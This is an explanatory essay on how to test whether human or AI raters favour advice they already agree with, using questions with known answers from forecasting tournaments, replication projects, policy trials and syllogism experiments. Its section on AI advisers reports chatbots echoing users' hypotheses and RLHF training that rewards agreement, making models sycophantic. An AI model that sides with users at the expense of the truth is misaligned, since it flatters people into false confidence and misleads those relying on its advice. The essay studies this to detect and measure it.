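# Using questions with known answers to test whether evaluators favour advice they already agree with

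## Why agreement bias is hard to see without known answers

Agreement bias means giving advice more credit for matching one's prior belief than the match deserves as evidence that the advice is correct. It can affect any *rater*, meaning a person or AI system that scores advice, chooses between two pieces of advice or decides whether to accept one. Researchers test for the bias using questions with checkable answers, because on other questions a rater who favours advice that matches their belief may have good reason to.

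Suppose a trade ministry official has to mark two AI-written memos on whether the country should keep its export controls on advanced computer chips. The official thinks the controls work, and gives eight out of ten to the memo for keeping them and five to the memo for lifting them. Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that civil servants increasingly use language models to read and analyse policy documents. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the UK Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what the models produce.

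The two marks alone can't show agreement bias, because any of three explanations would produce the same eight and five. The memo that scored eight may have had better evidence. The official may have spent ten years on trade policy and have sound grounds for the belief, in which case a memo that reaches the opposite conclusion probably does contain a mistake, even if the official can't point to it. Or the official may have accepted a weak argument because it supported that belief. No later event will show which explanation is right, because nobody will ever observe the results of the policy that the country did not adopt.

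Political scientists have struggled with the same problem for decades. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that people who believe something because they want it to be true respond to new information in much the same way as people who believe it on good prior evidence. Their participants, who judged real US ballot propositions, found reasons more persuasive when the reasons fitted what they already thought. A perfectly rational voter who sincerely trusted an earlier judgement would do the same, so this result alone does not show that the participants were biased.

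Advice is *congenial* if its conclusion matches what the rater believed before reading it, and *uncongenial* if its conclusion contradicts that belief. A preference for congenial advice is easy to measure, but the definition of the bias also depends on what rating the advice deserves, which is hard to determine.

### When agreement is good evidence

Suppose a rater and an adviser are each right on 70% of yes/no questions, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Over 100 questions, both will be right on about 49 (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong on about 9 (0.3 × 0.3). They agree on these 58 questions, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question must be the same. The adviser is right on 49 of the 58, or 84.5%. They disagree on the other 42, and each is right on 21 of them, so the adviser is right 50% of the time.

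Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, requires a rater in this position to trust advice they agree with much more than advice they disagree with, and the rater can work this out without seeing any answers. The more the rater knows, the bigger the difference should be. On questions that the rater gets right 95% of the time, the same adviser is right in only about 11% of disagreements, so the official is justified in giving a low mark to the memo they disagree with. If the official feels 95% sure but is right on only 60% of such questions, the adviser is right in about 61% of disagreements, and the low mark is a mistake. Reasonable use of a prior belief and agreement bias can therefore come with the same confidence and the same marks. The difference is whether the rater's accuracy justifies that confidence, which nobody knows on an open question.

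The arithmetic also depends heavily on the adviser and the rater judging independently. If the adviser repeats the rater's view, the two agree on every question and the adviser is right 70% of the time, because the rater is. Agreement then carries no information about whether the answer is right. A rater who still treats agreeing advice as 84.5% reliable overrates it by more than 14 percentage points, and may do so in good faith, not knowing that the adviser is repeating their view.

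That last case now arises in practice with chatbots. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modelled a user who tells a chatbot a hypothesis and gets back examples chosen to fit it. The user treats the examples as fresh evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses users might bring and the examples they might get, the probability of any given hypothesis is the same after the exchange as before, so the population of users makes no progress. Yet each user sees one supporting example after another and grows surer. The model doesn't assume that users want to be right. In the accompanying experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule behind triples of numbers (all three had to be even). Of those who received random triples that obeyed the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which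 had no special instructions about which triples to offer. So agreement bias, as defined here, depends on how much credit the rater gives a match and how much the match was worth as evidence, and needn't involve vanity or motive.

### How people judge advisers without feedback

Somebody who never learns the right answers still has to decide whom to trust. *Knowledge through social networks* (2024) describes two strategies for a source with no track record. A person can either assume the source is moderately reliable and never revise that estimate, or judge the source by how plausible its claims seem. People do use plausibility. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues gave participants short claims from named sources, such as a nurse recommending either plenty of fluids or valium for a bad cough. Participants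 lowered their opinion of a source after an unexpected claim and raised it after an expected one.

Whether this works depends on the independence condition, which Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) tested directly in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. Participants judged which of two boxes flashed on a screen held more dots, then saw a virtual adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. The software adjusted the difficulty so that each participant's first answers were right about 70% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half went straight to the next trial.

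When the advisers' errors were independent of the participant's, people rated the accurate advisers (right on 80% of trials) as more competent than the inaccurate ones (60%), and feedback made no reliable difference to this. The evidence is a little weak because the difference in ratings was not statistically significant among the 23 people without feedback when analysed alone, although accurate advisers did influence their answers more. Still, agreement served as a guide to accuracy roughly as expected from the arithmetic.

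In another experiment, the software set how often each adviser agreed with the participant separately from how often the adviser was right. The last two columns below follow from the rates that Pescetelli and Yeung programmed.

| Adviser's accuracy | Agreement with participant | Right when agreeing | Right when disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 81% | 75% |
| 80% | 60% | 92% | 63% |
| 60% | 80% | 69% | 25% |
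| 60% | 60% | 75% | 38% |

Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. An adviser who shared the participant's mistakes was rated as highly as one who was usually right. With feedback, accuracy had the largest effect, but agreement still had a smaller one, even between equally accurate advisers. This smaller effect is the closest these experiments come to showing agreement bias in the strict sense.

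Participants without feedback had almost nothing better to go on than agreement. Yet a rater who is right 70% of the time can't expect an independent adviser, even a perfect one, to agree on more than 70% of questions, so an adviser who agrees on 80% must share some of the rater's errors. Raters can notice this only if they know how often they are right, and an official who marks memos on export controls doesn't know that.

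The evidence is more mixed on how people choose advisers than on how they rate them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments with 360 people, using the dots task and questions about the dates of historical events. Without feedback, people picked the more agreeable of two advisers 61% of the time in the dots task and 63% in the dates task. When they had to choose between an agreeable adviser and an accurate one, there was no overall preference, because some people always chose the agreeable adviser and others always chose the accurate one. When given feedback in the dates task, they chose the agreeable adviser only 17% of the time.

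People don't always seek advice that matches their own conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) offered participants a choice of AI advisers on dilemmas, and the most popular, at 40%, shared the participant's reasons but recommended the other decision. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, by Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, found that some raters inferred too little from agreement. Its 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball from a jar in which most balls were green. Each adviser was equally likely to be perfect or to be right only half the time. With seven green balls in ten, an adviser who says "green" has a 58% chance of being perfect, and one who says "blue" has a 38% chance. About half of the participants who reported their beliefs didn't revise their opinion of the adviser at all, perhaps because they had little stake in the colour of a ball. It would be rash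 to assume that every rater favours agreement, or by how much, before measuring it.

### What a known answer adds

Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish judging a source by outcomes from judging it by one's own current beliefs. A clinic learns how reliable a pregnancy test is by comparing its results with who turns out to be pregnant, but a reader of policy memos usually has only the memo and an opinion. The paper simulated people who revised their trust in a source according to how well it fitted their beliefs, and found that belief and trust reinforced each other. Some groups split into camps that treated the other side's evidence as a reason to believe the opposite, without any motive to do so.

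A *resolved question* is one whose answer has been established by an event, a replication, a policy evaluation or a proof. The recorded answer, against which ratings are checked, is the *gold label*. With enough resolved questions, one can count how often congenial advice was right and compare that with the credit raters gave it. If congenial advice was right 84.5% of the time and uncongenial advice 50%, a rater whose confidence in each roughly matches those rates has no agreement bias, even though the ratings strongly favour congenial advice. A rater who puts 95% confidence in congenial advice and 20% in uncongenial advice has a large bias. If congenial advice was right only 70% of the time, the adviser may have just been repeating the rater's view, and even 84.5% confidence was too high. The *track-record benchmark* is the weight that agreement deserves, given how often congenial and uncongenial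 advice proved right on resolved questions.

Some tests for bias don't need the right answer. Little and Nunnari varied the order in which people received information, since order shouldn't matter to a rational reader. They found no effect of learning a party's endorsement early, but they did find one when people knew beforehand which side they would have to argue. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Thaler asked people how much they trusted a message that the true figure was above, or below, their own median guess. A Bayesian would trust both messages equally, so extra trust in the welcome one shows motivated reasoning.

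Both tests look for motivated reasoning, which is narrower than agreement bias. A rater who is sincerely but badly overconfident, and who then weighs each new fact correctly, would pass both. Only a record of right and wrong answers would reveal the overconfidence. That record must be reliable, though, and von Sydow and colleagues note that judging by outcomes assumes the outcomes are certain, which strictly speaking they never are.

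### Ratings that shape AI advisers

An official's bias over two memos affects one decision, but bias in ratings of a chatbot's answers can affect its later answers, because developers train chatbots partly on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a sycophantic answer, one that sides with the user at the expense of the truth, to a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how a reward model trained on such preferences can learn to reward agreement itself. In this account, training the chatbot to score highly on that reward model makes it more sycophantic whenever sycophantic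 answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones.

Selecting an AI adviser by its ratings carries a similar risk. Suppose the ministry tries out two systems on staff who are right 70% of the time. One answers independently, is right on 80% of questions and agrees with the staff on 62%. The other repeats what the staff already think, so it always agrees with them but is right on only 70%. If the ratings follow agreement, the ministry will choose the second system and will not be able to tell from the ratings that the first was more accurate.

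## Choosing questions whose answers are known

The ministry could tell its two AI systems apart by testing them on questions whose answers it can check. Most checkable questions would be useless for this, though. For example, everyone knows that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and the answer has no bearing on politics. A question can reveal agreement bias only if it has a well-established correct answer, raters disagree about it beforehand without already knowing that answer, and someone can argue plausibly for the wrong one. Across the set, the correct answers should also favour each side about equally often.

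Disagreement among raters matters because the test depends on *conflict items*, questions on which the advice that matches a rater's belief is wrong and the advice that contradicts it is correct. When a rater's belief is correct, a good judge and a rater who simply follows that belief will accept the same advice. They will choose differently only when the belief is wrong. If 90% of 200 raters already hold the correct belief, the question is a conflict item for only 20 of them. If the raters split evenly, it is a conflict item for 100.

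An even split also means that the same text supports the views of half the raters and contradicts those of the rest. Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, asked 662 students whether violent video games increase aggression; 397 thought so and 265 did not. They all read the same two summaries, one of a study that had found an effect and one of a study that had not, and rated each from 1 to 7. On average, believers gave the study with an effect 4.71 and the other 3.21, while sceptics gave them 3.36 and 4.15. The quality of the summaries can't explain why the two groups ranked them in opposite orders. But Greitemeyer had made up both studies, and scientists still disputed the real question, so the ratings don't show how much of the difference was justified by the students' beliefs.

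Greitemeyer did not invite psychology students, because they might have learned about the research in class. A rater who knows the answer will accept correct advice and reject wrong advice whatever their politics, and so will look unbiased. Asking raters whether they have read about the result identifies these people better than asking how sure they are, since a rater who is wrong can be just as sure.

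Balancing the questions so that each side is right equally often prevents a partisan rater from looking accurate by luck. Suppose the ministry picks 100 past questions about trade policy, and the supporters of export controls turn out to be right on 80 of them. An official who supports controls and accepts every memo in their favour will be right 80 times and look like an excellent judge. A colleague who opposes controls and rejects all those memos will be right 20 times. If each side were right on 50 questions, both officials would score 50.

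Researchers also need to balance questions on which something changed with questions on which the status quo held. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, and only 29% of the answers were yes. A rater who expected "no" every time would have been right on about 70%. Rewording questions can even out the yes and no answers, but a rater who always expects things to stay as they are will still get "Will the ceasefire hold?" and "Will the ceasefire collapse?" both right or both wrong.

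Someone who has learned that most predicted changes don't happen is right to doubt advice that predicts one, but will look too doubtful on a question set in which half of the predicted changes happened. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling raters about this proportion before they start.

Finally, if the wrong advice contains obvious mistakes, every rater will reject it and the test will show nothing. Forecasting tournaments have already produced many plausible arguments for wrong answers. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 55,463 explanations that forecasters gave for their predictions on 368 yes/no questions about world events between 2011 and 2015. The forecasters didn't know the outcomes when they wrote, so those who turned out to be wrong were arguing in earnest. Other people rated some of these explanations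 for quality.

### Forecasting questions

A forecasting question needs a resolution rule, which fixes in advance what counts as a yes, by what date and according to which source. For example, anybody can look up the answer to "Will the government add any type of chip to its published control list by 31 December?", whereas "Will the government get tougher on chip exports?" has no clear answer.

Even careful rules for choosing questions sometimes fail. Bosse and colleagues' agents drafted 14,073 questions, and other agents then checked them for ambiguity and for whether anyone could find the answer. After this check and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 remained. An expert forecaster resolved 100 of these by hand and decided that three should be annulled, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. The automated system had resolved four of the 100 incorrectly. Metaculus,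 a forecasting site where people write the questions, annuls about 8% of them.

A narrow rule for settling the answer can also remove the disagreement that made the question useful. An official who firmly believes that export controls work may have no view on whether a particular chip will be added to the control list by December. Researchers should therefore record what each rater believes about the exact question rather than infer it from the rater's general politics.

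Researchers should also check that some raters expect a yes and others a no. In 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity gathered predictions from 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Since both groups thought it very unlikely, nearly all of them would have disagreed with advice that predicted it, and the question couldn't have been used to compare raters from opposite sides.

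#### How much of a result is luck

An event's outcome doesn't show how likely it was. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been exactly right. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that nobody ever learns the true probability of a real event, so the winner of a forecasting tournament may simply have been lucky.

An invented example shows how much luck matters. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and one adviser forecasts 0.7 while another forecasts 0.4. Each adviser's *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

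| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the 0.7 forecast | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier score of the 0.4 forecast | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Lead of the 0.7 forecast | 0.27 | −0.33 | 0.09 |

The worse forecast gets the better score 30% of the time. The better forecast leads by 0.09 on average, but its lead on any one question is either 0.27 or −0.33. These values are 0.60 apart, so the lead's standard deviation across questions is 0.60 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.275, about three times the average lead.

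Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of luck. With N independent questions of this kind, the standard error of the average lead (its typical distance from the true average) is 0.275/√N. Researchers commonly want a difference of at least two standard errors before they believe it. An average lead of 0.09 reaches that threshold with about 37 questions, since (2 × 0.275/0.09)² ≈ 37.

With 37 questions, the lead still has only an even chance of reaching two standard errors, because luck will push it below its average about half the time. An 80% chance requires about 75 questions. Forecasts that are closer together need many more. If the true probability is *p* and the worse forecast misses it by *g*, the average lead reaches two standard errors at 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*g*² questions. If the true probability is 0.7, telling a forecast of 0.7 from one of 0.6 would take 336 questions.

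Real tournaments are rarely that large. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) compared ways of combining AI forecasts on the 202 questions of a Metaculus tournament. With that many questions, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, this is roughly the difference between forecasts of 0.7 and 0.52.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. Of Bosse and colleagues' 1,499 questions, 121 were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, where a single agreement could settle many of them at once in favour of the same side. Ten questions that depend on one agreement give little more information than one question.

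Luck affects tests of raters as well as tests of forecasters. A rater who always prefers the better of the two forecasts in the table will seem to have chosen badly on 30% of questions. This makes the results noisier, but it doesn't make the rater look biased as long as bad luck affects congenial and uncongenial advice equally often.

Differences in question difficulty are a greater danger. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributed 85.2% of the variation in seven AI models' Brier scores to the question and only 0.5% to the model. If the congenial advice in a test came from easy questions and the uncongenial advice from hard ones, the congenial advice would look better for reasons unrelated to the advisers. Researchers avoid this by offering both kinds of advice on the same questions.

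### Replicated findings

In a replication, researchers retest a finding with data the original study didn't use. Published findings suit a test of agreement bias because they often appear in policy advice, and because when one fails to replicate, the original article provides a plausible argument for the wrong answer.

Replication studies now provide several hundred questions with known answers. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to education. They found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original for 151 claims, or 55%. The rate by paper was 49%. Since about half replicated, it is easy to balance the set between "it replicated" and "it didn't".

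Whether a finding replicated depends partly on how replication is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The median correlation in their project was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. If a large replication found 0.10 where the original study had found 0.25, the new result might be statistically significant in the same direction, which meets the usual definition, but it would fail a definition that requires an effect of similar size.

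More sophisticated statistics cannot always settle whether a replication succeeded. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) tested these definitions on simulated data resembling the project's and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite verdict. The safest approach is to ask raters a narrow question, such as whether the replication found a significant effect in the same direction, and to prefer findings on which most of the definitions agree.

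Questions about the direction of an effect also have firmer answers than questions about its size. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a related project in which over 450 researchers reanalysed the original data from 100 papers. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, but only 34% found an effect of nearly the same size.

Even a clear replication result settles less than people tend to assume. A replication can fail by chance, or because the new participants differed from the original ones in a relevant way. A successful replication can also mislead. If researchers mistook a correlation in a survey for a cause, repeating the survey will probably lead to the same mistake. In one well-known experiment, people reported being less religious after looking at a picture of Rodin's statue *The Thinker*, supposedly because it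 made them think analytically. The experiment failed to replicate. In an interview for Social Science Space's *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020), the psychologists Suzanne Hoogeveen and Alexandra Sarafoglou said that this failure doesn't refute the theory that analytical thinking and religious belief are related. The replication therefore provides a gold label for advice about the picture's effect on religious belief, but not for advice about the theory.

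#### What people expect to replicate

Raters have opinions about such findings without knowing whether they replicate. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, or 67% when the researchers also told them how strong the original evidence was. The statistical models that Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) built in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* did only slightly better. They were right 70% of the time, about as often as prediction markets in which scientists bet on the results.

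The lay people were also too optimistic. They expected about 75% of findings to replicate, but the rate in such projects was between 50% and 60%. Suppose half the findings replicated, and people predicted success 75% of the time with 59% accuracy. Out of 100 predictions, 41 would be wrong: 33 would trust a finding that failed, and only 8 would doubt one that held up. In most conflict items, the answer the rater agreed with would then be that the finding replicates, and the correct answer would be that it doesn't. A rater who simply likes positive findings could therefore seem to have agreement bias. Researchers can correct for this by choosing more findings that people wrongly doubted.

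*Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (Reinero, Wills and colleagues, 2020) examined 194 psychology articles and found that neither liberal-slanted nor conservative-slanted findings were more likely to replicate. A difference would have made it hard to build a politically balanced set of questions. Doctoral students and members of the US public, from across the political spectrum, judged the slant of each abstract, and the result was the same whatever the judges' politics. There was modest evidence that findings with a stronger slant in either direction replicated less often.

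This is encouraging, but the sample included only articles that someone had already tried to replicate, and a researcher who picks 40 findings from it could still end up with 30 that favour one side. The method of judging slant is worth copying. If liberals and conservatives both read each question and say which answer their own side would welcome, the researcher doesn't have to guess.

### Settled policy outcomes

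The official in the ministry could never observe what would have happened under the other export policy. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning some people, schools or villages to a policy at random and leaving the rest as they were. The two groups are alike on average before the policy starts, so if the trial is large enough, a clear difference afterwards can be attributed to the policy.

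Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had AI models write questions from the detailed plans that economists often publish before running a trial. The models did not see the results, which kept the results from influencing the wording. Each question identified the policy, the outcome and the people affected, and wherever possible the date and the unit of measurement. The models wrote 14,103 questions about 39 papers. Many had no matching number in the finished paper, and others failed later checks, so only 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained in the main analysis. At that rate, a researcher would need to write about 1,000 questions to get 100 usable ones.

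Some trials still don't give a clear answer. If a trial estimates that a programme raised school attendance by one percentage point, with a margin of error of three points either way, it hasn't settled whether the programme works, and neither yes nor no should count as correct. Researchers should keep only results whose margin of error rules out the opposite answer.

Experts don't seem to know the answers to questions of this kind in advance. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of study results before they are out, has covered subjects many people have opinions about, such as an extra year of preschool and age checks on adult websites. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 projects on the platform, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but those who specialised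 in the field were no more accurate than those who didn't. Forecasters who felt more confident were less accurate. A rater with strong views on preschool therefore probably doesn't know the answer, and may well trust those views too much.

On average, the forecasters also overestimated the policies' effects. If every question asked whether a programme worked as well as people had expected, the correct answer would usually be no, and a rater who distrusts government programmes would appear to have good judgement. The questions can avoid this bias by asking which of two programmes worked better, or whether an effect was above or below a figure chosen so that raters disagree.

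#### Firm in one place, disputed as a general lesson

A single trial of cash payments to poor families in one district can establish that the payments raised school enrolment there, but it can't establish whether such payments raise enrolment in general.

Vivalt measured how well results generalise, using 635 earlier evaluations of development programmes. For each of 47 combinations of a programme and an outcome, such as cash payments and enrolment, Vivalt left out one study at a time and predicted its result from the others' pooled results. Half of the predictions missed by more than 0.093 standard deviations of the outcome, and the average miss was 0.170. If the pooled effect on enrolment were 0.10 standard deviations, the next study would have about a 50% chance of finding an effect outside the range 0.01 to 0.19. Some of the prediction error comes from chance variation in the study left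 out, and some of the rest probably comes from real differences between places.

Two officials can agree about the results of a trial of cash payments in one district and still reasonably disagree about extending the payments to the whole country. A question must therefore name the place and period to have a firmly known answer. The advice must keep to the same place and period, because results from one district aren't enough to judge whether a memo arguing that cash payments work everywhere is right or wrong.

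The policies that people argue about most are often difficult to randomize. Two of Vivalt's 39 papers, one on banning phones in schools and one on banning the purchase of sugary drinks with US food aid, were not randomized trials. Both compared the change over time in places that adopted the policy with the change in places that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. A rater who doubts that assumption may reasonably reject the label, and a researcher could mistake the doubt for agreement bias. One solution is to use such policies only when several studies with different methods agree.

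### Wrong labels

Mathematical proofs give more certain answers than any policy study. In 2026, AI agents solved several famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids. But hardly anyone's political beliefs depend on the answers, so these questions are better for testing whether raters can recognise a correct argument than for testing whether they favour their own side.

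Calculations in physics seem almost as certain, yet experts get them wrong too. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems and their answers from physicists. The researchers at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong, then consulted the physicists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers accepted more than one answer.

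Social science has many errors too. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may be trivial, but a researcher who takes a gold label from a published table should check the number first.

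Wrong labels, even random ones, can be enough to make a rater look slightly biased. In the earlier example, the rater and the independent adviser are each right 70% of the time, so agreeing advice is right 84.5% of the time. Suppose that 5% of the gold labels are wrong, which is about the error rate that Bosse and colleagues estimated for their automated system. Agreeing advice will then appear to be right only 81% of the time, while disagreeing advice will still appear to be right 50% of the time. A rater who correctly gave agreeing advice 84.5% confidence would seem to overrate it by 3.5 percentage points.

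Errors that favour one side are worse, and careless checking can introduce them. A researcher who rechecks only the surprising labels will correct the errors that went against their own expectations and leave the others. Rechecking a random sample from each side is safer, as is giving the job to somebody who doesn't know how the raters responded.

### Hindsight and leaked answers

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was predictable. For example, after the *Thinker* experiment failed to replicate, its lead author said, "In hindsight, our study was outright silly," according to The Psychologist. Yet a journal had published the experiment, so at least some experts had found it convincing at the time.

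Hindsight can spoil a test in two ways. Raters who have heard the answer may misremember what they used to believe, so researchers can't tell which advice the raters already agreed with. Researchers also know the answer, and may write weak arguments for the side that turned out to be wrong. To avoid both problems, researchers can record raters' beliefs before the answer is known and take the arguments from explanations that forecasters wrote while the question was still open.

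Researchers often limit web searches to dates before the event so that raters, or the AI systems that write the advice, see only information available at the time. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions and found that later information repeatedly got through, partly because a page with an old date may have been updated since. Using a fixed set of documents saved before the event avoids this problem. AI raters may also have memorised the outcomes during training.

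To guard against leaks, Vivalt left out any trial whose findings, even partial ones, had become public before the test period began. The AI models had no web access and had to report any result they remembered. Vivalt also inspected the papers for which many forecasts were almost exactly right, in case the plan itself had revealed the answer, for instance by including results from a pilot study. Researchers could check human raters similarly, by asking afterwards whether they recognised the study and looking closely at anyone who got nearly everything right.

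Collecting the ratings before the answer exists is the surest protection, because raters can't look up or half-remember an event that hasn't happened, and researchers can't choose questions to suit an outcome they don't know. However, researchers have to wait for the results and can't balance the correct answers in advance. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported on its 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the next group will not resolve until 2030.

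## Designing the comparison between congenial and correct advice

For each question, the researcher prepares two memos, one arguing for yes and the other for no, that are as alike as possible in length, tone, sourcing and stated confidence. Before showing a rater either memo, the researcher records the rater's own answer and how confident they are in it. A computer then picks one of the two memos at random, and the rater reads and judges it. The rater learns the correct answers only after judging the last memo.

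In the earlier example of a trial of cash payments to poor families in one district, the question could be whether the payments raised school enrolment there within a year. They did, but the officials taking the test don't know that. Half think the payments worked (the believers) and half think they didn't (the sceptics). Two memos are enough to produce every combination of congenial or uncongenial and correct or wrong advice.

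| | Correct memo: the payments raised enrolment | Wrong memo: the payments did not raise enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| **Congenial** | A believer reads it | A sceptic reads it |
| **Uncongenial** | A sceptic reads it | A believer reads it |

This one question can't show whether the believers are biased, because they happen to be right. Each official can fall into only two of the four cells on any one question. Over 40 questions, an official will be right about some and wrong about others, and so will fall into all four.

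An official who is right on 28 of the 40 questions will read about 14 memos that are congenial and correct, 6 that are congenial and wrong, 6 that are uncongenial and correct, and 14 that are uncongenial and wrong. Congenial memos are correct 70% of the time and uncongenial ones 30%, even though the computer chose every memo at random. So agreement is still evidence that a memo is correct under random assignment, and a reasonable official will prefer congenial advice.

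If the questions split officials evenly, the average official gets 20 of the 40 right, and about ten memos fall into each cell. Congenial advice is then no more likely to be right than uncongenial advice. Officials who are usually right more than half the time have no way of knowing that these questions are different, so the researcher should tell them beforehand that about half of all officials get these questions wrong.

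### The syllogism experiments

Psychologists developed this design to study logical reasoning. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students four short passages, each containing a syllogism (an argument with two premises and a conclusion), and asked whether the conclusion followed. In one example, the premises are that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although most people know that to be true. Swapping the terms let the researchers vary whether a conclusion was believable while using almost the same words.

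| Share of students who accepted the conclusion | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 92% | 46% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 92% | 8% |

The students accepted believable conclusions as often when the logic was bad as when it was good. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 22 later studies with 993 participants. They found that believable conclusions made people more willing to accept an argument but, on the whole, no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* applies the same design to AI systems.

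Evans and colleagues told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to judge only whether the conclusion followed. Under that instruction, students should give no weight to what they already believe about cigarettes, so any effect of belief is a mistake. That standard doesn't apply to policy advice, because an official judging whether a memo's conclusion is true is entitled to use what they know. The researcher must therefore compare the effect of belief with the track-record benchmark, not with zero.

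Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to political facts in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*. In two studies, 446 and then 1,359 Germans judged whether claims about climate and migration were true. The researchers balanced true claims with false ones, and claims whose correct answer suits the left with claims whose correct answer suits the right. For example, building an electric car takes more energy than building one with a combustion engine, which suits the right, and the Arctic had about a third more summer ice in 1980, which suits the left. In the first study, participants were more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, even after the researchers allowed for each claim's difficulty and each person's overall accuracy.

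Stolp and colleagues kept 20 of their 30 candidate claims, partly by dropping claims on which people's politics didn't predict their accuracy in the expected direction. This is sensible for ranking people from more to less biased, but it exaggerates the average bias because it tends to remove claims on which politics made no difference. A researcher who wants to measure the average bias should fix the set of questions before seeing whether politics affects the answers.

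### Recording what raters believe

Stolp and colleagues used people's general politics to infer which answers they would find congenial. This is quicker than asking people what they believe about each question, but it's often wrong, and the errors make the measured bias smaller than the true bias. Suppose officials accept congenial memos 30 percentage points more often than uncongenial ones, and an official's party predicts their belief about a question only 80% of the time. Then 20% of the memos the researcher labels congenial will be uncongenial, and 20% of those labelled uncongenial will be congenial. The measured difference will be only 18 points, or 30 × (0.8 − 0.2).

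Questions about general politics also make it hard to separate loyalty from knowledge, since people on different sides have usually read different things. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that the usual study designs often can't support conclusions about what causes partisan judgements.

*The Fake News Effect* used messages that referred to each person's own median guess on the exact question. Its roughly 1,000 American participants thought that messages suiting their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from a reliable source. If the researcher had asked only which party they supported, ordinary differences in belief could have explained this result.

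For yes/no questions, raters can give a probability from 0 to 100% that the answer is yes. This measures both their answer and their confidence, and it identifies raters at 50%, who have no existing belief for the advice to match.

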